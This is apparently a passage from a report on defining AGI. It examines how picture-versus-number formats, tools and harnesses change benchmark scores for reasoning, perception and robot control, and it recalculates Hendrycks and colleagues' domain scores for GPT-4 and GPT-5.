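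Mitchell and a larger team later repeated the comparison with better models in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). They gave three models all 480 ConceptARC puzzles, which cover 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". The models had to produce the final grid and state the rule in words. In some runs, the models could write and run Python code.

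| | Numbers | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | 73.0% | – |

o3 did slightly better on the number version than people did on the pictures, so anyone who saw only the middle column would wrongly conclude that it could hardly reason.

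The rules the models stated confirm that their scores on pictures understated how often they understood the puzzles. Given pictures and Python, o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid on only 29.2%. For Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often got the size of the grid wrong, and they had to return their answers as rows of numbers, while people used an editing tool. So a model could see the picture, understand the rule and still lose the point when writing out the answer, which is a failure of neither perception nor reasoning.

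Scores on the number version have the opposite fault, because a model can produce a correct grid while giving a wrong or unintended rule. This happened with about 27% of o3's correct grids, compared with about 7% for people. One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. That rule fits the examples, but the colour numbers are arbitrary, and looking at the pictures gives no reason to place red after blue. Beger and colleagues also report preliminary signs that models have overfitted to the standard colour numbering in the original ARC puzzles.

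The number score is still a much better estimate of o3's reasoning, though it is probably too high. The comparison with people is less secure, because o3 and people were each tested in the format that suited them. People in this study were not given the number version, and a 5 × 5 grid of numbers is unpleasant to read.

### Describing the picture first

In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated perception from reasoning by splitting the task into two stages. In the first, a model describes each picture in words without seeing the others, so it can't notice a pattern across them. In the second, a model gets the descriptions along with the pictures and looks for the rule.

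When the same model did both stages, scores rose by 11 to 13 percentage points on three sets of puzzles. GPT-4o went from 8% to 20% on Mini-ARC, a simplified version of ARC, and from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO, in which the solver finds what one group of drawings shares and another lacks. A much weaker model, LLaVA-1.5, went from 22% to 34.5% on ACRE, a test of working out which objects make a board light up.

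Wang and colleagues attribute these gains solely to better perception, which seems too strong, because writing a description also gives a model more text to reason from. Their next experiment avoids this problem. They kept LLaVA-1.5 as the reasoner on ACRE but replaced its own descriptions with GPT-4o's, and its score rose from 34.5% to 82.5%. GPT-4o working alone scored 93%. The two models were 71 points apart when each worked alone, and giving LLaVA-1.5 the better descriptions closed 60.5 of those points. This suggests that LLaVA-1.5 could do most of the reasoning but often failed to identify what was in the pictures.

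The team also reviewed the models' failures and attributed about 80% of them to perception. They classified each failure by the earliest step that went wrong, so if a model misread a picture and would also have reasoned badly, only the misreading counted. In their sample from Mini-ARC, 39 of GPT-4o's 44 errors began with perception when it worked straight from the pictures. With descriptions, perception errors fell to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13, so some of the misreadings had evidently masked bad reasoning. Even with descriptions, GPT-4o failed about four-fifths of the full set.

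### Spatial tasks in both forms

The SPACE benchmark gives a more mixed result than picture puzzles like these, which can suggest that perception is always to blame. In *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2024), a team at Apple adapted classic psychological tests of spatial ability and presented nearly all of them both as images and as arrays of text characters.

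On the small-scale tasks, GPT-4o averaged 40.1% with images and 65.2% with text. Part of that gap is artificial. The team warns that some text versions are substantially easier, and in mental rotation, for example, they replaced three-dimensional objects with flat patterns. Other tasks match closely in the two forms. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four of them:

| Task | Model, images | Model, text | People, images | People, text |
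|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering the order in which blocks lit up | 56.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Adding two grids of dots by a rule | 48.0% | 91.5% | 98% | 98% |
| Saying where an object would be from another viewpoint | 21.8% | 50.0% | 80% | 75% |
| Finding the way through a maze | 2.2% | 10.0% | – | – |

In the first two tasks, the pictures were clearly the problem, since the model was nearly perfect without them. In the third, where guessing would score 25%, text helped a good deal, but the model still did much worse than people. It failed the maze task with both pictures and text, so better vision alone would probably not have been enough.

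The navigation tasks are clearer still. Ramakrishnan and colleagues led models through an environment and then asked for the direction from one landmark to another. GPT-4o got 29.5% right with a map as a picture and 28.7% with the same map as text, so text didn't help. Random guessing would average 25%. People got 82.9% right with the picture and 66.7% with the text, so text made the task harder for them.

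A sceptic could say that an array of characters is also a kind of picture, and that a model reading it one piece after another may lose track of what is above what. To check whether models understood the arrays, the team asked them non-spatial questions about the arrays, which they could answer. All of these models are more than two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Still, the same model on the same benchmark failed some tasks because of its vision and others because of its spatial reasoning.

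### What GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores measure

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player must explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. People play on a coloured screen, while software receives each frame as a grid of up to 64 × 64 numbers, each standing for a colour, much like the number version of the puzzle above.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* doesn't say whether Astra also received a picture of the screen, but the notes Astra kept while playing fit the number format well. Astra referred to mechanisms by the numbers of their colours, writing of extending "8" and retracting "10", and gave positions as coordinates such as (24,20). Its scores are therefore more comparable to o3's 77.1% on number puzzles than to o3's 5.6% on pictures, and they are very weak evidence about whether Astra can see.

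The gap between Astra's two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, isn't due to perception either. ARC Prize ran the games with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test). In the standard one, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the other, it kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software compressed long histories. The headline scores also come from different effort settings, but the gap is about the same at maximum effort (62.7% and 98.6%). So the gap mostly reflects how well Astra copes when it has to rebuild its understanding from notes.

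OpenAI's announcement quoted the 99.9% figure, which is a reasonable measure of the ability to explore an unfamiliar system and work out how it behaves. Astra at maximum effort, with its reasoning preserved, also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage in the standard harness as well, so it reports both results. Whether the standard harness adds irrelevant difficulty depends on whether the test is meant to measure memory.

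### Tests that are meant to be visual

In 2024 Isaac Galatzer-Levy and colleagues gave several models parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. The models scored at or above the 98th percentile of people on verbal comprehension, while those that could process images scored between the 0.1st and 10th percentiles on perceptual reasoning. The perceptual reasoning tasks require both seeing and reasoning, so the low scores couldn't show which had failed, although people often cited them as proof that AI couldn't reason visually. The models tested are also now several generations old.

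*Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VisFactor, a benchmark for multimodal large language models (MLLMs). It contains 20 visual subtests from a 1976 test battery that has a separate subtest for each narrow ability. Of the 39 models covered in the latest version, GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 55.9%, compared with 78.8% for university students. It scored 82.9% on the battery's 45 text-only subtests. Those subtests measure other abilities, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the model's vision limited its VisFactor score.

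The individual subtest scores follow the same pattern. GPT-5.5 scored 96.7% on choosing a diagram that shows how categories are related, a task that depends mostly on knowing what the words mean, while the students scored 51.7%. On three tests of recognising incomplete or obscured images, it scored 5%, 6% and 12.5%, while the students scored at least 55% on each.

The oddest result is on a test that asks only whether two pictures are identical. GPT-5.5 scored 39.6% and the students 91.7%. Yuan and colleagues find middling scores strange on an easy task that people would either manage or not, and they conclude that models lack genuine reasoning. But comparing two pictures takes very little reasoning, and the scoring may explain much of the oddity. Guessing would earn 3.13%, which is the chance of getting five yes-or-no questions right in a row. If a model has to get five right to earn a point,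 one that judges each pair correctly 83% of the time will score 0.83⁵, or about 39%. GPT-5.5's perception may just be fairly good but unreliable.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests even simpler abilities, using 388 questions of the kind found in books for young children, such as following one line through a tangle, matching an object to its shadow or counting blocks. It excludes pictures that need much reading or cultural knowledge. Adults scored 94.1%. The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, about 20 points behind six-year-olds in a small pilot study. On connecting lines, the model scored 13.2% and adults scored 89.5%.

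These tasks take little reasoning, so perception seems the likely cause of failure, but models may also have trouble putting the answer into words. A child can trace a tangled line with a finger without having to describe where it goes. Chen and colleagues therefore made a second version in which models draw on the picture. Image generators showed some promise at following lines but weren't reliable.

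The scores were very different by July 2026, when the Chinese developer Kimi (2026) reported 90.5% on BabyVision for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for its own Kimi K3. These models could use Python to crop, enlarge and measure the pictures, so their scores aren't directly comparable with January's.

Models can score much higher on visual tests when they can use Python. On ZeroBench, a set of very hard image questions, Fable 5 answered 23% correctly at least once in five attempts without Python and 46% with it. Kimi K3 went from 23% to 41%. Whether this counts as better sight depends on what the test is meant to measure. Burnell and colleagues, who evaluate a whole system with its built-in tools, would count it. Someone interested in the model's own perception might object that using Python is like taking a ruler and a magnifying glass into an eye test.

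More recent tests also require expert knowledge. On Chartography, a benchmark of professional charts in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6% and GPT-6 Astra scored 71%. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* tested models on 161 questions about scientific images and counted a question as solved only if the model answered it correctly in all three attempts.

| Test | Best model | Score | People |
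|---|---|---|---|
| VisFactor | GPT-5.5 | 55.9% | 78.8% |
| BabyVision, January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7% | 94.1% |
| BabyVision with Python, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% | 94.1% |
| ZeroBench with Python, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 46% | – |
| Chartography | Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% | – |
| VIALS-AA, with Python and image tools, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 64% | – |

Current models appear to have nearly caught up with adults on young children's picture puzzles, at least when they use tools. But the strict scoring of VIALS-AA shows that their sight is still erratic. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Astra each solved about three-quarters of the questions at least once, but Kimi K3.1 Pro solved only 45% every time and Astra 63%.

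### Hearing, rhythm and music

The same kind of comparison works for sound, with a recording of a tune in place of the picture and a MIDI file, which lists each note's pitch, start and length, in place of the rows of numbers.

In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Core Music Perception Tasks* (2025), Brandon Carone, Iran Roman and Pablo Ripollés tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni on both recordings and MIDI. The models had to judge how syncopated a rhythm was (how much it stressed the notes off the beat), recognise a melody after it had moved to a different key, and tell types of chord apart. They were close to perfect with MIDI but did worse with recordings, and neither worked examples nor prompts that encouraged step-by-step reasoning helped much. One would expect this pattern if the models understood rhythm and harmony but couldn't hear them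 well.

However, MIDI simplifies the task more thoroughly than the number grids do. A music student can tell whether a chord is major or minor without hearing it, by counting the steps between the listed notes. In CHC terms, the MIDI version tests knowledge of music theory more than auditory processing. The high MIDI scores therefore show that the models' reasoning is not at fault, but they are not evidence that the models can hear.

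Broader tests of hearing don't separate perception from reasoning as clearly. MMAU, a 2024 benchmark, contains 10,000 clips of speech, music and everyday sounds, with questions that often need expert knowledge. The best model initially scored about 53%, compared with about 82% for people. By late 2025 the best models had passed 75%. A higher score on such a test may come from better hearing or from more knowledge of music and machinery.

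Many voice assistants first turn speech into text and pass only the text to a language model. Such a system could get a perfect score on a hearing test made up of questions about what a speaker said, but it can't tell whether the speaker was being sarcastic, because the transcript leaves out the tone of voice.

### Right answers without the picture

That is the opposite error, in which a score overstates perception. It is also common in tests with images. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study, MMStar, in which a model scored 42.9% on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with pictures, without seeing the pictures.

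A model can sometimes answer a question about a picture without seeing the picture. The question may give away the answer, as in "Who painted this Surrealist picture of melting clocks?" The model can often rule out implausible options in a multiple-choice question, and the question and its answer may have been in its training data.

The remedy is to rerun the test without the images. For example, a model might answer 80 of 100 questions correctly with the images and 45 without them. If the 80 include those 45, the images let it answer 35 of the 55 questions it otherwise missed, or about 64%. That is a better measure of its vision than 80%. Both scores must come from the same model, because a model that knows more will also guess better without the images.

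Music tests have the same weakness. Yongyi Zang and colleagues found in 2025 that text-only models, given no audio, scored up to 56.4% on MuChoMusic, a leading set of multiple-choice questions about recordings. That score matched or beat those of most models that process audio. Models that process audio also scored well above chance when the researchers replaced the music with random noise.

Some test designers use pairs of images to prevent blind guessing. Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe two such benchmarks, in which the same question has a different answer for each image in a pair. A model that ignores the images will tend to give the same answer twice and get at least one wrong.

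Guessing answers without using the image also helps explain how Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU but 49.7% on BabyVision. MMMU rewards knowledge that a model can learn from text, while BabyVision was designed not to.

### What this means for a definition of AGI

A definition of AGI that leaves out the visual and auditory domains can still test perception, as the working-memory items of Hendrycks and colleagues show. Picture puzzles also bring perception into reasoning scores. o3's score on a reasoning test changed by more than 70 points depending on whether the puzzles were presented as pictures or numbers. The exam pages in the weaker Metaculus question similarly bring perception into its mathematics requirement. To exclude perception, a definition has to specify the form of every test it uses.

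A definition that includes perception can penalize the same weakness twice. If vision is one domain and the reasoning domain also relies on pictures, a model with poor vision loses marks in both. Hendrycks and colleagues risk the same double counting with working memory. The simplest solution is to test reasoning in whichever form a system handles best, as examiners do for people who are blind or deaf, and to measure perception only in its own domain.

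### Is finding the structure part of the job?

A good objection to treating the number version as the fair test of reasoning is that whoever wrote out the numbers had already done some of the work. If each cell in the nine-cell puzzle is 30 pixels wide, the picture has 90 × 90 = 8,100 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that is 24,300 numbers, while the text version has nine. To reduce the picture to nine numbers, somebody had to notice that it consists of cells, that each cell has a single colour and that nothing else matters.

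Picking out what matters is trivial in a grid puzzle that nine numbers can describe, but it may be most of the problem in a kitchen or on an X-ray, where nobody supplies such a description. People often call someone intelligent for seeing what matters in a confusing situation, before they have deduced anything from it.

One mistake in the VIALS-AA results shows how hard it can be to separate perception from reasoning. The question was about the position of a faint protein spot marked "22". Grok 4.7 looked at the image 20 times, drew grids and guide lines, and measured carefully. It could read the label and its arithmetic was fine, but Artificial Analysis thinks it measured from the printed label and its arrow instead of from the spot.

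Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, go further and treat ARC as an entirely visual task. They trained an image-processing network from scratch on only ARC puzzles, without language, then trained it a little more on each new puzzle's examples. It solved 60.4% of the original ARC test, close to the average person's score. A system built for vision can therefore do much of what others had called abstract reasoning.

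But o3 did well on similar puzzles by reading numbers, so vision is only one way to solve them. The objection is right that finding structure in raw input takes intelligence, and a model that could reason only about neatly prepared facts would be much less general than a person. But the raw input doesn't have to be an image. In ARC-AGI-3, a full frame contains 4,096 numbers, and nobody tells the player which of them form a wall, a door or a guard. Astra, when ARC Prize let it write code, wrote its own programs to pick out the objects in each game. A lawyer who finds the one clause that matters in a 90-page contract does something similar with text. The objection is therefore a reason to require an AGI to find structure for itself, which a tester can check in any modality, including text.

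## Is control of a body a separate ability or an application of general intelligence?

People disagree about what else an AI would need to pull a zipper if it can already pick out the right path for the zipper in a picture.

One view is that controlling a body is an application of general intelligence, like playing an unfamiliar video game. If so, a strong general model with a camera and motors should learn to use them with little special training, and better general models should control robots better. The other view is that it is a separate ability, in which case motor skill should lag behind reasoning, need a lot of its own data, and improve little when a model gets better at other things.

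Studies of people give mixed evidence on whether control of a body is a separate ability. General motor skill correlates fairly well with working memory, but scores on steering tests also share a large factor specific to those tests. Machines allow a cleaner test because an engineer can connect the same model to a robot in several ways and see where the model fails.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could match adults at draughts and some intelligence tests, but that it was extremely hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox.

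His explanation was that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them very good at it. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people are still rather bad at it, which is why it seems hard. Catching a ball seems easy because the brain does the work without our noticing.

That explains why programmers struggled to write rules for catching a ball, but it's less clear why a machine couldn't learn to catch one from examples. A newer explanation is that there are too few examples, since people write much less about their movements than about their reasoning. If this is right, the gap should shrink as robots get more data.

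The paradox also depends on which tasks one picks. Many tasks are hard for both people and machines, or easy for both, and so are not examples of it.

### Where a language model fits in

Engineers usually divide the control of a robot into layers.

| Layer | Example | How often the robot needs a new decision |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a goal | Clean up the spill | Once |
| Planning steps | Find a rag, go to the spill, wipe it | Every minute or so |
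| Directing the hand | Move the gripper 3 cm left and close it | Often several times a second |
| Commanding the joints | Set the angle or force of each motor | Often 50 times a second or more |

The top two layers mostly involve deciding what to do, which Burnell and colleagues count as reasoning and planning. The bottom two mostly involve carrying out that decision, which they count as generation.

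Language models were first used in robotics for high-level planning. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes SayCan, a Google system from April 2022 in which a language model broke a job such as cleaning a spill into small steps. Other software had to turn a step such as "pick up a rag" into movement, and this turned out to be the bigger obstacle.

Google announced RT-2 in July 2023. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) calls it the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics. Google took a language model that could process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, so that it produced positions for the gripper instead of words. Engineers call such a system a vision-language-action model. The largest version could issue only one to three commands a second.

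GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, can also direct a robot's gripper. According to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), Astra chose where the gripper should go, and ordinary software worked out the joint angles. It put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Both tasks need about the same amount of planning, so the difference in success probably comes from carrying out the movements.

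### One model, several ways to control a robot

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically at Anthropic in *Claude plays robotics*, using models that predate GPT-6. They let each model set motor forces itself, write a Python program to do it, train a new controller by trial and error, or instruct an already trained controller.

The models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly. None of them ever got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor. In simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, they only had to direct the gripper, but the best model completed just 5.5% of the tasks.

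Language models did far better at kitchen tasks when they supervised a vision-language-action model, but the pair usually did worse than the vision-language-action model alone. The best supervisors lowered its performance only slightly and helped it with tasks it couldn't do alone. So the language model was useful on tasks that required reasoning, and mostly lowered performance on the rest.

This looks like good evidence that carrying out a movement is separate from deciding on one. However, several models wrote Python programs that kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, about the length of the test. A model that can't balance a robot by thinking about each joint may be able to write a program that does. Writing that program is an application of general intelligence, even though the program itself has very little intelligence.

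People can't set joint forces by deliberate reasoning either. When you stand up, your cerebellum and spinal cord coordinate most of the muscles, and you couldn't describe what they did. A model that uses a ready-made walking controller similarly doesn't work out the joint forces itself. Burnell and colleagues would allow such a controller if it were built into the system.

Anthropic found a similar split in Project Fetch, in which people and models program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at the tasks that people had completed less than a year earlier, but it still struggled to move the ball precisely.

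### From passing the butter to loading the dishwasher

In 2025, language models had trouble even deciding what a robot should do. For its *Butter-Bench*, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, connected several models to a robot vacuum cleaner and asked them to help deliver butter in an office. The robot had no arms, and existing software drove the wheels, so the models needed almost no motor skill. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people operating the same robot averaged 95%. Better motor skill wouldn't have helped the models, and the hardware wasn't to blame, since people succeeded with the same robot.

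The models of late 2026 are much better. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. They worked as coding agents, writing and running programs to do this.

For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, after which it kept only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. This tests learning as well as control, because a model that memorised where a cup stood in practice would fail.

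GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Failed episodes could earn partial credit, so Astra's overall score was higher than its success rate, at 71.0. Its 39 failures must have averaged about 26 points out of 100 ((7,100 − 6,100) ÷ 39).

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Playing a given melody on a toy piano | Astra succeeded every time |
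| Adding a number on an abacus | Astra succeeded every time |
| Fitting a part onto a cart | Astra succeeded every time |
| Walking to a goal without moving a package | Every model succeeded every time |
| Putting a dish in a dishwasher | Five dishes in 90 episodes, across all models |
| Putting laundry in a washing machine | No model finished with a single item in the drum |

The worst failures came on the tasks that required the least reasoning, as Moravec would have expected. A four-year-old could tell you what to do with the laundry, while the abacus requires arithmetic. If controlling a body were simply an application of general intelligence, one would expect the worst failures on the tasks that required the most reasoning.

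But Astra can do some precise work, since the part on the cart had to be fully seated, and it can also handle some cloth. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports a test by the robotics company XDOF, which used real two-armed robots and repeated each of 16 tasks 30 times. Astra's average success rate was 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done before. Earlier models had failed in all 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt.

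### Do cleverer models make better robots?

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares the two views most directly. It combines many robot benchmarks into one rating. Across 21 language models, this rating had a rank correlation of 0.81 with results on 13 coding benchmarks.

The application view predicts this correlation. The correlation also counts against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's claim, quoted in *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*, that language isn't related to the hard problems of robotics "in any way". But these models control robots by writing code, so part of the correlation may exist only because both scores partly reflect coding ability.

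The newest models fit the pattern less well. GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, which multiplies its odds by about nine (10^(382/400) ≈ 9). Fable 5.2 rates 190 points higher than predicted, which multiplies its odds by about three. Also adjusting for a broader measure of general intelligence hardly changes either figure. By contrast, Google's models improved a great deal at coding from Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, but only a little at controlling robots.

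Playground thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have been training their models specifically to use robots, though it says public results can't establish this. If Playground is right, general ability contributes a lot to a model's control of robots, and special training adds considerably more. Neither the view that control of a body is a separate ability nor the view that it is an application of general intelligence predicts both effects by itself.

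Models built for robots provide further evidence that special training matters. Physical Intelligence, a company that trains such models, tested its own on a set of household robot tasks, and it succeeded 52% of the time on average. An ordinary vision-language model given the same task training, but no earlier training on robots, completed none of the tasks and got an average of 9% of the way through. This fits the separate-ability view, but the ordinary model was probably far smaller than Astra.

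By November 2026, language models held the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every model designed only for robots. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest a month earlier in which four leading language models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but lost to a specialist at actions such as opening doors and pouring.

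One failure in that contest shows how hard it can be to separate knowledge from skill. A language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and couldn't lift it. When instructed to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. It had the necessary motor skill but didn't use the handles until instructed, although it could surely have explained what they are for.

### A robot specialist in a car factory

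The most impressive success rate comes from a specialist model, Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model, which Parada (2026) introduces in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. DeepMind worked with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik to use it in humanoid robots on car production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robots took metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed, succeeding 96% of the time.

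凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) explains that two models shared the work. One kept track of the whole job, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Google's engineers therefore separated deciding what to do from carrying it out. They evidently found this division useful, though that doesn't show that one model couldn't do both.

DeepMind hasn't said how many attempts the 96% is based on. If it was 24 out of 25, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 99%, while 960 out of 1,000 would narrow that to about 95% to 97%.

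The result is also very weak evidence about generality. The robots did one job, sorting brackets, which wouldn't show general intelligence in a person either. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that Apptronik's chief executive said a few weeks of additional training had improved performance significantly. The trial does show that current robot hands are good enough for some real factory work, so poor hardware can't explain every failure.

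### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the state of robotics refutes claims that AI is already general. In July 2026 he pointed out that there were no household robots, and no self-driving cars that learn as quickly as people do.

In his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun asked how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours when self-driving systems need vast amounts of data and practice. He later added that a ten-year-old can clear the table and fill the dishwasher without training, and linked both examples to Moravec's paradox. He argues that people learn a model of how the world works, mostly by watching it, and can then pick up new skills quickly. He thinks language models lack such a model.

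LeCun makes two different points, and the one about household robots is weaker. Robots might be missing from people's homes because they cost too much, their batteries run out or they could fall on a child, none of which has much to do with intelligence. The dishwasher results from Artificial Analysis support him better than the lack of products does, because these practical problems don't affect a simulated robot.

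His point about learning speed is more serious, because nearly every definition of AGI includes learning. But a 17-year-old has spent 17 years seeing, moving and being driven around before the first driving lesson. A fairer comparison would use the time a robot takes to learn a new task after its general training.

On that comparison, machines no longer look so slow. Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of data for most of its household tasks. Astra mastered fitting the part onto the cart after only five practice episodes. 机器之心 also describes a demonstration where Astra watched a recording of a person doing a new task, then did it with a robot arm on the first attempt. A single demonstration is weak evidence, and a 52% success rate would be dangerously low for driving. Still, reliability seems to be a bigger problem for machines than learning speed.

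### Is the body or the mind at fault?

People who think robots are held back by their bodies usually blame the hardware, a shortage of data, or latency (the delay between seeing something and responding to it). Researchers can test each of these explanations.

One way to test a robot's hardware is to have a person operate it by remote control. If they can load the dishwasher using only the robot's cameras and grippers, the hardware doesn't explain why an AI fails at the same task. Companies operate robots this way every day to record training data. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of the household tasks that Physical Intelligence attempted says he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors. The company's robots learned to do both from camera images alone after enough demonstrations, so the obstacle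 was a lack of data rather than missing hardware.

The effect of latency is easy to test in a simulator, which can be paused while the model computes its next command. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second. Their models took 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce each command, which made them roughly 200 to 400 times too slow to do this in real time. The researchers therefore paused the simulator between commands, but the humanoid still never stood up, so latency was not the only obstacle.

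For slower work, latency mainly makes tasks take longer and cost more money. The best language model in Playground's ranking fully completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. *Robot-Use Agents* attributes the delay partly to slow internet connections, which clearly aren't a cognitive fault. But Burnell and colleagues regard speed as partly cognitive, since it also depends on how a system approaches a problem. Their example is a self-driving car, which must spot a hazard in time for the information to be useful.

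The way engineers connect a model to a robot can also hide what the model can do. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time on a hard object-selection test when it guided a two-armed robot by sight, but only 25% of the time on an easier test when it had to choose from a menu of ready-made movements using written descriptions. The Decoder reports the reverse in another system, where coding models did worse with raw camera images than with another model's written description of the scene. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks ability until someone has tried several ways of connecting it.

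| Suspected cause | How to test it | Result that would clear the mind of blame |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A person operates the same robot | The person fails too |
| Latency | Stop the simulator while the model thinks | The model now succeeds |
| Connection to the robot | Give the same model other controls or inputs | The model now succeeds |
| Too little data | Add demonstrations and change nothing else | Harder to say |

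The last row is harder because a shortage of data isn't really separate from intelligence. If a robot needs a thousand demonstrations of something that a person learns from one, it is worse at learning. But if it has never had the experience that every toddler gets from dropping things, calling it stupid would be unfair. The best test would be to give a robot model a very broad range of experience, then count how many demonstrations it needs to learn something new. If the number falls towards what a person needs, the robot mainly lacked experience, but if it stays high, the robot is worse at learning.

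The evidence so far favours a mixed answer. Choosing goals and planning steps for a robot look like applications of general intelligence, and general models became good at them without much help. Fast control of the joints looks like a separate ability in machines, as it largely is in people. The two views conflict over the work in between, such as fitting a plate into a rack. General models were very bad at this work in July 2026 and had improved a lot by November, perhaps because their developers had begun to train them for it.

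### Physical AGI

Some researchers avoid the dispute by using a separate term. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026) defines physical AI as systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world, with continuous feedback and under real-world constraints. Its ultimate goal is "physical artificial general intelligence" (physical AGI). The chapter on physical AGI covers generalising to unfamiliar settings, working with people, cooperating with other machines and improving without human help, so dexterity alone wouldn't be enough. Gemini Robotics 2.5, for example, wouldn't qualify just by sorting brackets, however reliably it did so.

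The term "physical AGI" is useful because someone can say that GPT-6.2 Astra is close to AGI but far from physical AGI without contradicting themselves. It also distinguishes real bodies from simulated ones. CSET counts virtual bodies as embodiment, but a system that had only moved a simulated humanoid wouldn't be acting on the physical world.

Using both "AGI" and "physical AGI" doesn't settle what "AGI" means. Physical AGI could be AGI with an additional skill, or it could be the complete form of a general intelligence that AGI without a body achieves only in part.

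## How far does including or excluding these abilities move a model's score?

The framework by Hendrycks and colleagues is the easiest to recalculate with domains added or removed, among those that list human abilities, because they published a score for each of their ten domains. They scored GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) out of 10 in each domain.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
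| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI Score** | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally because they don't know which abilities matter most in an AI. Reasoning tests predict people's performance on many other mental tests, but they may not do so for machines. The researchers accept that other weights could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, treats the freedom to choose weights as a weakness. CHC theory supplies the list of domains, but evaluators still have to choose the weights, the modalities to test and the way to combine the results.

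### Recalculating the totals

Leaving out seeing and hearing means subtracting a model's visual and auditory points and dividing the rest by the 80 points still available. GPT-5 loses 4 + 6 = 10 points, which leaves 47 out of 80, or 58.8%. GPT-4 has no visual or auditory points, so its score rises to 27 out of 80, or 33.8%. The same kind of arithmetic gives the other rows of this table.

| Change to the definition | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
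|---|---|---|
| None | 27/100 = 27% | 57/100 = 57% |
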